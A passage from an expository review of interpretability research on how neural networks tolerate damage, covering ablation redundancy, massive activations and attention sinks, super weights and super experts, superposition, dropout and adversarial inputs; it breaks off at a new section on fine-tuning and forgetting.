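Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. He ablated features, directions in the model's activations that represent properties of the input, and measured the effect on features in a late layer. For three features A, B and C, he calculated

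R = |effect of removing all three| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|).

The ratio averaged 0.59 for triplets with related biological roles and 0.74 for pairs. Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy. The effects clearly overlap, but a chain of features would give the same result. If A acts only through B, removing either one has an effect of 1 and removing both also has an effect of 1, which gives a ratio of 0.5 although neither has a backup. Each triplet took its features from three different layers, so chains are a real possibility. The one triplet that combined different biological roles had a ratio of 0.56, so the overlap may not even depend on the features carrying similar information. Eight triplets are too few to settle this.

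Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same sets of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the scores. The scores were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found a set for which they differed by 3.09 logits, 87% of the intact model's score. The circuit had matched the model well before any heads were removed, so that comparison alone would have missed the mismatch.

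### What one ablation can show

A large drop after one ablation shows that the model does not work normally on those inputs with that replacement in place, though some of the drop may come from the replacement itself, as Li and Janson found. A small drop shows that the model can do without the part on those inputs, but the part may have contributed a lot before it was removed. For example, the name movers supplied most of the correct name's advantage, yet removing all three reduced that advantage by only 5%.

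Compensation is a bigger problem for ranking parts than for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair, although borderline parts may be misclassified. Rankings suffer more because repair differs between parts and between tokens. Comparing a part's total effect with its direct effect shows where compensation is hiding its contribution. To find out whether a copy or a counterweight is responsible, an experimenter also has to ablate the later part, both in the intact model and after removing the earlier one.

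## Why can the loss of a few weights or neurons destroy a large language model?

Most transformers can lose a whole layer with little harm, yet many large language models stop producing sensible text after losing a handful of neurons. In the cases that researchers understand best, the model depends on a huge number that an early layer produces for the first token of every text. This number carries almost no information about the text, but later layers learned to work with it present.

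### Collapse from three neurons

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, which found that random neuron loss does little damage, also describes a search for the smallest set of neurons whose removal disables a model. The search adds noise to the input and ranks neurons by how much their activations change. It then zeroes neurons from the top of the ranking until perplexity rises tenfold. In Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights, zeroing three neurons was enough. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10 to about 22,000, and scores on all seven benchmarks fell to zero.

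All 21 models tested had such a set, of 3 to 45 neurons. Larger models did not always need larger lesions, since three neurons were enough both in the smallest model, which has half a billion weights, and in Google's Gemma-7B. The severity also varied. Perplexity reached only 101 in Qwen2.5-32B after it lost 45 neurons, but exceeded 10²¹ in Gemma-7B after it lost three.

When asked for the capital of France, a 70-billion-weight model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 after losing one critical neuron and 0.46 after losing two. The probability dropped suddenly to 0.000005 after the model lost the third. In two small Llama models with four critical neurons each, the experimenters zeroed every combination of those neurons. The table gives the highest perplexity for each number of neurons zeroed.

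| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Any one of the four neurons is enough to keep the model working. This fits the idea that they back each other up better than it fits the paper's explanation, that they form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. If each needed the others, losing one should already disable the rest. The model fails when all four are lost because nothing outside this small set can take over their function.

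### Super weights and massive weights

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* credits earlier work by Yu and colleagues with discovering super weights, individual weights whose removal can ruin a model. These weights are in the part of an MLP block that writes its output to the residual stream. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) found in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* that removing super weights does not cause this damage in every language model.

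Some values in the residual stream, called massive activations, can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) traced them to a few hidden neurons in one early MLP block and named the weights that feed these neurons massive weights. In Llama-3-8B, the weights feeding the top five neurons make up 0.0005% of the model.

Zeroing those weights lowered the model's average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 73.0% to 39.4%. Oh and colleagues then kept the weights of the top five neurons and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices. This removed several thousand times as many weights, but accuracy fell only to 71.0%. Even in Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, zeroing the weights of the top five neurons lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 38.1%.

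Random damage can occasionally be just as destructive. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small Meta model, in which every bit of the stored weights had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. In some cases, flipping a single bit reproduced the collapse. Unlike zeroing, flipping a bit can turn a small weight into a large one, so a weight that was unimportant before the flip can cause the collapse.

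### How a model comes to depend on one activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how massive activations arise and what they do. The sequence in Llama 2 7B is roughly this:

1. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. The early attention blocks therefore apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text, which pushes its stream towards one particular direction.
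2. The MLP block in the second layer responds very strongly to that direction. It writes values in the thousands to a few positions of the stream.
3. The skip connections carry these values forward. Later blocks add amounts that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activation dominates the first token's stream through most of the model.
4. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.
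5. Near the end of the model, another block writes values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which cancels the massive activation.

The response in step 2 grows with the square of the match between the token's stream and the trigger direction. If h is the normalized stream, s the trigger direction and λ a large constant, the value written is approximately

λ (s · h)².

A match ten times as strong produces a value a hundred times as large, so only a few tokens get a massive activation. Whether a token gets one depends much more on its position than on its meaning. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues checked, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first. Periods and line breaks sometimes produce one later in a text because, like the first token, they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

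Normalization connects the massive activation to the sink. Suppose the first token's stream is (1000, 3, −2, 4) in one text and (1000, −5, 1, 2) in another. Dividing each by its size gives about (1, 0.003, −0.002, 0.004) and (1, −0.005, 0.001, 0.002). Every head therefore receives almost the same vector for the first token whatever the text is, and can easily learn to recognize it.

A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to what the head does. Attending to the first token adds almost nothing to the head's output, so it effectively switches the head off. Sun and colleagues found that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and they interpret the sink as a way to ignore distant text when it isn't useful.

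This also suggests why losing the activation is so harmful. Suppose a head gives the sink 95% of its attention and the other tokens a total of 5%. If the sink stops attracting attention and the other tokens keep their relative shares, their total rises from 5% to 100%. The head's output becomes about 20 times larger, even though the head isn't relevant to the text. If this happens in many heads, irrelevant signals fill the residual stream. In Li and Janson's terms, this would be spoofing, because the massive activation carried little information. Replacing the activation with its average instead of zero should therefore do much less harm.

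Normalization may also explain the sudden collapse in the small Llama models. Suppose four neurons each add 100 to a massive activation, and the rest of the first token's stream has a size of 10. With all four neurons working, the activation is 400 and makes up 99.97% of the normalized stream. With only one left, it is 100 and still makes up 99.5%, but it disappears when that neuron is lost too. Most of the critical neurons in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* are in the same part of the MLP block as super weights, and they cluster in the earliest and latest layers, where models create and cancel massive activations. But the paper reports that ranking neurons by the size of their activations was a poor way to find the critical ones, so they may not be exactly the neurons that create and cancel massive activations.

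### Removing the activation and the sink

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether massive activations cause attention sinks. In Llama 3 8B, they removed only what the first layer's MLP block adds to the first token. That token's residual stream then stayed within twice the size of the others, instead of growing to about 100 times their size. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in the layers with sinks give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, but none did after the ablation. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations over several layers, and removing one layer's contribution had only a partial effect.

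This lesion removes both the activation and the sink, so we can't tell from it which loss does the damage. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the massive activation in the stream of Qwen3-4B but blocked the first token's input to every attention block after the layer where the activation appears. In a copy of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the average score on five tests fell from 64.4% to 37.9%. Losing the first token as a target for attention can evidently cause severe damage on its own.

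However, the damage depended heavily on the model and the test. When Shi and colleagues applied the same block to a copy fine-tuned on mathematics, its score on GSM8K stayed at about 21%, and its score on harder problems fell only from 43.0% to 38.3%. Partial blocks harmed neither copy. The instruction-tuned copy still averaged 64.6% with 70% of the first token's input removed.

### Which design choices create the dependence

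Massive activations are not needed for good predictions. Sun and colleagues trained a series of models, each with seven billion weights, on the same data, changing one design choice at a time. The table gives some of their results, including the sink ratio, which measures how much of the model's attention goes to sinks.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
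|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Pre-LN) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training only on predictions late in a text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

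Pre-LN allows massive activations because nothing limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. Normalizing each block's output before adding it limits the addition and sharply shrinks the massive activations. The attention sinks remain, so models can create them without massive activations. Gated attention removes the need for both. It multiplies each head's output by a number computed from the current representation of the text, so the model can switch a head off directly. Gates that did not depend on the text failed to remove the sinks.

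The MLP design mattered less than the mechanism in Llama 2 might suggest. Massive activations and sinks also appeared in a model with no MLP blocks, although its largest activation was only 637. Some training settings changed the two in opposite directions. Without weight decay, the largest activation tripled while sinks became less common. Training only on predictions preceded by at least 1,024 tokens made sinks rare, as expected if sinks mainly help a model ignore distant text, but produced the largest activations of all.

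These experiments measured perplexity, sinks and activation size, but did not test whether the altered models survive targeted lesions better. A model that creates its sinks in another way may just have a different weak point.

The best evidence on lesion tolerance comes from Oh and colleagues. They found that Gemma-2, Google's second generation of Gemma models, lost almost no accuracy when they zeroed its massive weights. It lost no noticeable accuracy even when they zeroed both of the matrices that contain them. Gemma-2 normalizes the output of each block as well as its input:

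y = x + N(f(N(x))).

Gemma-2 also had no attention sinks. The extra normalization is probably not the only reason, because the models Sun and colleagues trained with it still had sinks. Gemma-2's tolerance may come from the normalization, the missing sinks or some other difference from the Llama models.

Oh and colleagues also changed how much existing models depend on massive weights, which is stronger evidence than a comparison between model families. During fine-tuning, they randomly switched off massive weights with a probability that fell gradually from 80% to zero. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, using LoRA or DoRA, two common methods for this. The table shows average accuracy on five tests after they set the massive weights of the top three neurons to zero.

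| Model and method | Ordinary fine-tuning | With dropout on massive weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, DoRA | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B, LoRA | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B, DoRA | 56.4% | 73.3% |

The intact Llama model scored about 76% with DoRA whether or not it had trained with this dropout, so greater tolerance did not reduce its accuracy. The result shows only that the model can learn to tolerate the lesion it trained with, much as dropout protected the small networks of Morcos and colleagues against losses up to the dropout rate. Similarly, Qwen3-4B averaged 62.2% when Shi and colleagues fine-tuned it with the first token's input to attention fully blocked, compared with 37.9% when they added the block only after fine-tuning.

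*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that the critical neurons stayed the same after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that zeroing them still caused collapse. Subramanian and colleagues found that super weights are also poor targets for training. When they trained only these weights in two OLMo models, between 100 and 8,192 at a time, accuracy fell to chance. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same matrices improved the models.

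### A comparison of vision-language models

Fragility also seems to vary among models that answer questions about images. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) zeroed neurons in the late layers of three such models. A neuron here is one position in the residual stream.

In PaliGemma, a Google model, zeroing 1,000 random neurons out of 2,048 in one layer lowered accuracy from 97% to 96%. In Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, zeroing 2,000 out of 3,584 raised accuracy from 55% to 57%. For LLaVA, Mann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer would be right, and used the classifier to choose five neurons in the second-to-last layer. Zeroing these five together lowered accuracy on identifying objects from 100% to 91.7%, while zeroing five random neurons had no effect.

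Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA relies on a small set of late neurons, whereas PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL spread the same information widely. They attribute this difference to LLaVA combining image and text information later. The evidence for such a sharp contrast is thin. LLaVA lost chosen neurons, while the lesions to half a layer in the other models were random, and there is no matching random lesion for LLaVA. Zeroing ten chosen neurons is a fairer comparison, and it lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 0.7 points and Qwen2-VL's not at all. But LLaVA's overall accuracy fell by only 2 points, or four questions out of 200. Qwen2-VL started at 55% accuracy, which left less room for damage to show.

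The survival of PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL is consistent with the finding that losing three neurons can cause collapse. Their lesions were three layers before the end of the model, whereas the most destructive lesions in language models are usually in an early layer.

### Dispensable and indispensable experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP block in most or all of its layers with many smaller ones, called experts. A router in each layer sends every token to only a few of them. Experts take up memory even when inactive, so engineers want to remove as many as possible.

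Mixture-of-experts language models can often lose a large share of their experts with little harm. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, performed as well as before with about half its experts removed, and sometimes slightly better with a quarter removed. Its scores fell more steeply when more than half were removed. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes removing neurons inside the experts instead of whole experts. Six models kept 90% to 98% of their performance when three-quarters of these neurons remained, but 44% to 88% when half remained.

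A few experts are indispensable. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the experts that create massive activations, which they called super experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144 experts, and DeepSeek-R1 has ten among 15,677. Su and colleagues tested each model with its super experts removed and, for comparison, with the same number of random experts removed. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

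| Model and test | Intact | Random experts removed | Super experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 0.0 |

Both tests consist of difficult mathematics problems, which these models solve by writing long chains of reasoning. On MATH-500, the damaged models nearly always repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. When Qwen3-30B-A3B answered without its long reasoning mode, the same lesion did less harm, lowering its average on nine mostly multiple-choice tests from 70.2% to 55.0%. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, so perplexity alone would not have shown that the model had lost almost all its ability to reason. Small errors in each prediction probably build up over thousands of tokens.

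The mechanism is the same as in ordinary transformers, except that the router helps create the weak point. It gives the super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token, and they then produce the massive activation. Removing all three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated its massive activations and reduced the attention going to the sink by about 90%. Post-training did not change which experts were super experts in any of the three model families where Su and colleagues made the comparison. Mixtral, a model with 256 experts, has just one super expert. Oh and colleagues had independently found that its router sends the first token almost entirely to a single expert in the layer with massive weights.

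For the remaining experts, the size of an expert's output does not reliably predict how much damage removing it does. *FN-Prune* (2026) attributes this to the normalization that follows. Suppose the rest of the stream has size 4 and an expert adds an update of size 3. If the update points in the same direction as the rest, removing it shrinks the stream from 7 to 4, and normalization completely undoes the change. If the update is at right angles to the rest, removing it changes the normalized stream from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0), so later blocks receive a different input.

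Scoring experts one at a time can also miss the importance of experts that can compensate for each other's loss, just as zeroing single neurons missed the critical sets in the small Llama models. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) therefore included interactions between experts when choosing which to remove. This worked better than existing methods in three models with up to 122 billion weights. The advantage was greatest when many experts were removed and the models were tested on long tasks that used many different combinations of experts.

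## Does storing many features in few neurons make a network more fragile?

The neurons whose loss makes a language model collapse carry almost no information about the text. Most other neurons carry some, and many respond to several unrelated features. Deleting such a neuron damages every feature it helps to represent, so a network that packs more features into the same neurons might be easier to break. But each feature may also be spread over many neurons, in which case losing one neuron does little damage to that feature.

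### How a layer can hold more features than neurons

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a network small enough to analyse closely. Its input is a list x of n feature values. The network compresses the list into m hidden neurons, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

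h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of the weight table W is one feature's direction, which is how strongly each neuron responds to that feature. Multiplying the neurons' activations by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives a reading of each feature along its direction. Adding b shifts each reading up or down, and ReLU replaces negative readings with zero.

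The smallest case has two features and one neuron, with weights 1 and −1 and b = 0. If x is (0.8, 0), the neuron's activation is 0.8, the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns them into the correct output, (0.8, 0). If x is (0, 0.6), the activation is −0.6 and the output is (0, 0.6), which is also correct. But if both features are present and x is (0.8, 0.6), the activation is 0.2 and the network outputs (0.2, 0), which is wrong for both features.

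Overlap therefore causes few errors when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Suppose each of the two features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. At least one is present in about 2% of inputs, but both are present in only 0.01%, so the network errs on about one in 200 of the inputs that contain at least one feature. If each feature were present in half the inputs, the network would err on a third of them.

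Without the ReLU, the trade-off has a simple form. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance, training roughly minimizes

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum penalizes leaving features out. The second penalizes interference, the false reading that one feature produces along another's direction. In this linear network, an extra feature never brings enough benefit to pay for its interference. ReLU changes the balance because it erases negative interference whenever only one feature is present, and a negative b also erases small positive interference.

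Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on five features with two hidden neurons. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Language models almost certainly use superposition at their output. Llama 3 8B, for example, computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also places language models in a regime of strong superposition, although "robust" in its title refers to a steady relation between a model's width and its loss, not to resistance to damage.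 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that this analysis measured only the output stage, not the layers in between.

### Sharing neurons and spreading features

A network can have superposition, where several features share a neuron, without redundancy, where several neurons carry the same feature. In the two-feature example, one neuron carries both features and no other neuron carries either, so deleting it removes both. A layer could also have redundancy without superposition, for example if each feature had ten neurons of its own.

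A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Superposition produces such neurons, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that finding them does not prove superposition. For example, two neurons might represent two features by the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are at right angles. Adding the two activations recovers the first feature, and subtracting them recovers the second.

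This layer has as many neurons as features, but it is still fragile. Losing the second neuron creates interference that the intact network did not have, because both features then produce the same activation in the first neuron and later layers can't distinguish them.

### What random neuron loss does

The effect of losing neurons is easy to calculate if every feature spreads over the whole layer in a random pattern. Suppose the layer has m neurons, and each feature's direction v has an entry of either +1/√m or −1/√m for every neuron, with the sign chosen at random. One feature of interest is present together with k others, all at strength 1. Reading the layer along v gives

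reading = 1 + Σ (v · vᵢ),

where the 1 is the feature's own signal and the sum over the k other features is interference.

Each overlap v · vᵢ is the sum of m terms, each +1/m or −1/m with equal probability, so its mean is zero and its variance is m × 1/m² = 1/m. The sum of the k overlaps has variance k/m, so the typical size of the interference is √(k/m), and the ratio of signal to interference is √(m/k).

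Now delete a random fraction p of the neurons. Each neuron supplied 1/m of the signal, so the signal falls to 1 − p. The variance of the interference falls to (1 − p)k/m, because each overlap now has only (1 − p)m terms. The ratio becomes

(1 − p) / √((1 − p)k/m) = √((1 − p)m/k).

With 1,000 neurons and ten other features present, the ratio is 10 in the intact layer. It falls to about 7 when half the neurons are removed, 3.2 when 90% are removed, and 1 when 99% are removed. Connectionists expected this graceful degradation from distributed knowledge.

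At the other extreme, each feature has its own neuron, like the "grandmother cell" that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes as a naive theory of the brain. Losing half the neurons then erases half the features and leaves the others intact. The table compares several ways of using the same 1,000 neurons, with ten other features present in the cases where features can interfere.

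| Arrangement | Features stored | After losing a random half of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | 1,000 | About 500 vanish, the rest are unharmed |
| Two opposite features per neuron | 2,000 | About 1,000 vanish, in pairs |
| Ten neurons per feature, none shared | 100 | Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of vanishing, and most keep about half their strength |
| Every feature on every neuron, at right angles | 1,000 | None vanish, and interference appears, with a ratio of 10 |
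| Every feature on every neuron, random directions | 100,000 | None vanish, and the ratio falls from 10 to 7 |

The last two rows separate the effect of superposition from the effect of spreading, because every feature uses every neuron in both. When the feature directions are at right angles, the intact layer has no interference. The lesion disrupts this exact cancellation and leaves a ratio of √((1 − p)m/(pk)), which is 10 when half the neurons are gone. With 100 times as many features, the ratio is 7. On this measure, superposition makes the damaged layer only somewhat worse, and spreading stops features from vanishing.

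The formula depends on how many features are present at once, not how many are stored. But the number stored matters when a later layer has to decide which features are present. Suppose the later layer counts a feature as present if its reading exceeds half the normal signal. At a ratio of 10, interference pushes an absent feature above that threshold about three times in ten million. Losing half the neurons lowers the ratio to about 7, and the error rate rises to about two in ten thousand. A layer with 1,000 features in random directions would then produce about 0.2 false detections per input, and a layer with 100,000 would produce about 20. By this test, storing more features does make a layer more fragile.

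### Where trained models differ from the calculation

The false detections depend on the threshold between present and absent falling along with the signal. After the damage, a feature that used to read 1 reads about 0.5. If the threshold stays at its trained value of 0.5, the later layer misses the feature half the time, but false detections almost disappear. Normalization in transformers can restore some of the lost signal strength, but a fixed bias like b can't adjust to the damage.

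The calculation also treats all neurons as equal, so it doesn't account for massive activations. It predicts no noticeable harm from losing three neurons out of thousands, but that lesion destroyed Qwen2.5-72B.

Real features do not spread evenly over a layer either. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes ablating neurons in GPT-2 that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word, such as the financial sense of "bank". The model's accuracy at telling the senses apart fell 8 points from its normal 73%. Ablating neurons that respond equally to both senses lowered accuracy by less than one point. But skills do not usually occupy separate sets of neurons. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), pruning neurons from a network that had learned several subtasks did not completely remove the unwanted subtasks.

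A targeted lesion can do much more harm than a random one of the same size, even when every neuron carries the same share of each feature. If features are stored as random directions, two of them have the same sign at about half the neurons. Deleting the other half makes the two features indistinguishable, whereas deleting a random half leaves their directions nearly at right angles. Damage can also build up with depth, because a false detection in one layer adds to the interference in the next.

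### What dropout does to features

The dropout penalty on squared weights favours sharing a signal among inputs that carry the same information. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, reach a similar conclusion from information theory. They treat each dropout layer as a noisy channel that erases a fraction D of its neurons. If the network stores information as densely as possible, with no redundancy, each layer destroys a fraction D of whatever is left. Out of a capacity C, only

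C(1 − D)^N

survives N layers. A redundant code allows each layer to repair the damage before passing the information on, so the network can carry about C(1 − D) all the way through. With a dropout rate of 20% and ten layers, the dense code keeps 11% of the capacity and the redundant code 80%.

Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout and found that the information did not decay exponentially with depth. They conclude that dropout leads networks to spread each feature over several neurons, which also makes the neurons polysemantic. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses this argument to explain why large language models should tolerate dropped neurons. The argument gives little reason to expect such tolerance in current models, because developers mostly train them without dropout.

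Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that dropout reduces the number of features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a large set of candidate features, with only a few active at a time. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

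Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The team trained small networks to classify groups of four bits by whether they had an odd or even number of ones. Dropout rates ranged from zero to 90%, and F fell steadily as the rate rose, by up to half.

Both findings can hold if a layer's capacity is fixed. A layer with room for 64 independent signals can hold 64 features once or 32 features twice. Dropout favours storing fewer features and protecting each one by spreading it over more neurons. The neurons can still be polysemantic, because 32 features that each spread over many neurons have to share them.

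Bereska and colleagues propose this explanation, and wider networks did lose fewer features, as it predicts. But they did not measure how many neurons carried each feature. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the network may have failed to learn some of the missing features.

In a very small network, dropout can concentrate features in single neurons. The blog post *superposition and dropout* adds dropout to the hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' model. With five features and two neurons, the network never stored more than two opposite pairs of features, and each pair lined up with a single neuron. The post suggests this happens because, when a feature is spread over n neurons, the chance that they all stay on is only (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the dropout rate. Superposition increased only when features were frequently present and differed in importance.

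This network had fewer neurons than features, so it had no room for backup copies. Dropout probably spreads features out when a network has spare neurons, and otherwise mainly reduces how many features it stores.

### Superposition and adversarial inputs

Researchers have tested superposition much more often against altered inputs than against lesions. An adversarial input is one changed slightly to make a network fail, such as a photograph with noise that a person wouldn't notice. Elhage and colleagues allowed changes of up to a tenth of the average input's size and found that their toy networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

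The mechanism relies on many small overlaps adding up. Suppose a layer stores 400 features in 100 neurons, and each overlaps with a target feature by about 0.1, some positively and some negatively. An attacker changes each feature by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the target's reading, so the reading rises by 400 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.4. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the reading would typically move by only 0.02. A change of the same overall size to the target feature alone would move it by 0.2. The attack works because it activates a combination of features that normal inputs almost never contain.

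Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition changes a network's vulnerability to adversarial inputs, and the reverse, using networks with 100 features and 20 hidden neurons. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with the number of features per neuron (a correlation of about 0.99). The trend also held under a gradient-based attack, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks on adversarial inputs made them less vulnerable and reduced superposition.

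Stevinson and colleagues forced superposition by giving a network fewer hidden neurons than classes. The attacks they found by trial closely matched those they had calculated from the overlaps between features. When they gave the network as many neurons as classes, the features settled at right angles to one another and all 1,000 attacks failed. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable to attack.

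The evidence from larger networks is indirect, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18 image classifiers more accurately than those of normally trained ones, and they take this as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues counted effective features instead and found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. It as much as doubled the count in small networks that sorted images into two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in those that sorted them into ten. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them.

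In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks because it leads a network to drop the features that an attacker can easily change, and fewer features need less overlap. Elimadi made 30 of 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of these levels.

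The exact match is less surprising than it looks, because the attacks could swamp the weak features completely. They could change an input by a tenth of its average size, or roughly 1 in this setup, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. Keeping the weak features would therefore have done little to help the network. The result supports the explanation, but in a case designed to show it clearly, and natural features differ from one another more gradually.

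### Attacks on inputs and damage to neurons

Robustness to adversarial inputs is a poor guide to lesion tolerance. An attack changes the input to create an unusual combination of features, whereas a lesion damages the neurons that represent the input. The amount of harm also depends on different quantities in the two cases. In the random arrangement, doubling the number of stored features makes the strongest attack about 1.4 times as effective, but it doesn't change the ratio of signal to interference after neuron loss, as long as the number of features present at once stays the same.

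A network can resist adversarial attacks but be fragile to lesions, or the reverse. If each feature has its own neuron, an attacker has no interference between features to exploit, but deleting a neuron erases a feature. Storing features along random directions, each spread across many neurons, leaves the network open to attack but makes no single neuron essential. Adversarial training might make a network more tolerant of lesions if the network dropped some features and used the freed capacity for backups of the others, but it might also leave that capacity unused.

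No one seems to have directly measured how lesion tolerance varies with superposition. The survey by Shi and colleagues finds no general evidence that superposition improves robustness, and the robustness tests it describes alter the inputs rather than the network. A direct test would be easy to run in the toy model by varying the sparsity of the features, deleting hidden neurons and recording how well the network still reconstructs its input. The test would also have to control how widely each feature spreads across neurons, because the calculation suggests that this matters more than the number of features.

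In the nearest experiment on language models, *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three models of one to two billion weights, before and after pruning some of the weights. They counted a feature as surviving if the two autoencoders had closely matching directions for it. Rarely active features survived much more often than frequent ones. After they removed the smallest 30% of weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features share more of their weights with other features, which would make overlap a source of fragility.

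Rare features may instead match before and after pruning because the autoencoders started from the same weights. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different random starting weights agreed on fewer than 4% of their features, so much of what an autoencoder finds depends on where it starts. The comparisons before and after pruning used the same random seed as their reference, which probably means the same starting weights. Rare features get few updates during training, so they may have stayed close to those weights in both autoencoders.

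The survival of a feature's direction is also a poor guide to what the model can still do. Borobia and colleagues ablated features one at a time and found that those that survived pruning affected the output no more than those that did not. When the pruning method Wanda removed half the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 65% of the rarest features counted as survivors, but perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000.

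## Does tolerance to weight damage predict how much a model forgets in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model on new material often makes it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lesions and fine-tuning both replace the trained weights θ with θ + Δ, where Δ is the change to each weight. A model that keeps its abilities under one kind of change might also keep them under the other. If so, a quick test that adds random noise to the weights could predict how much the model would forget in an expensive fine-tuning run.

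### Distance and curvature

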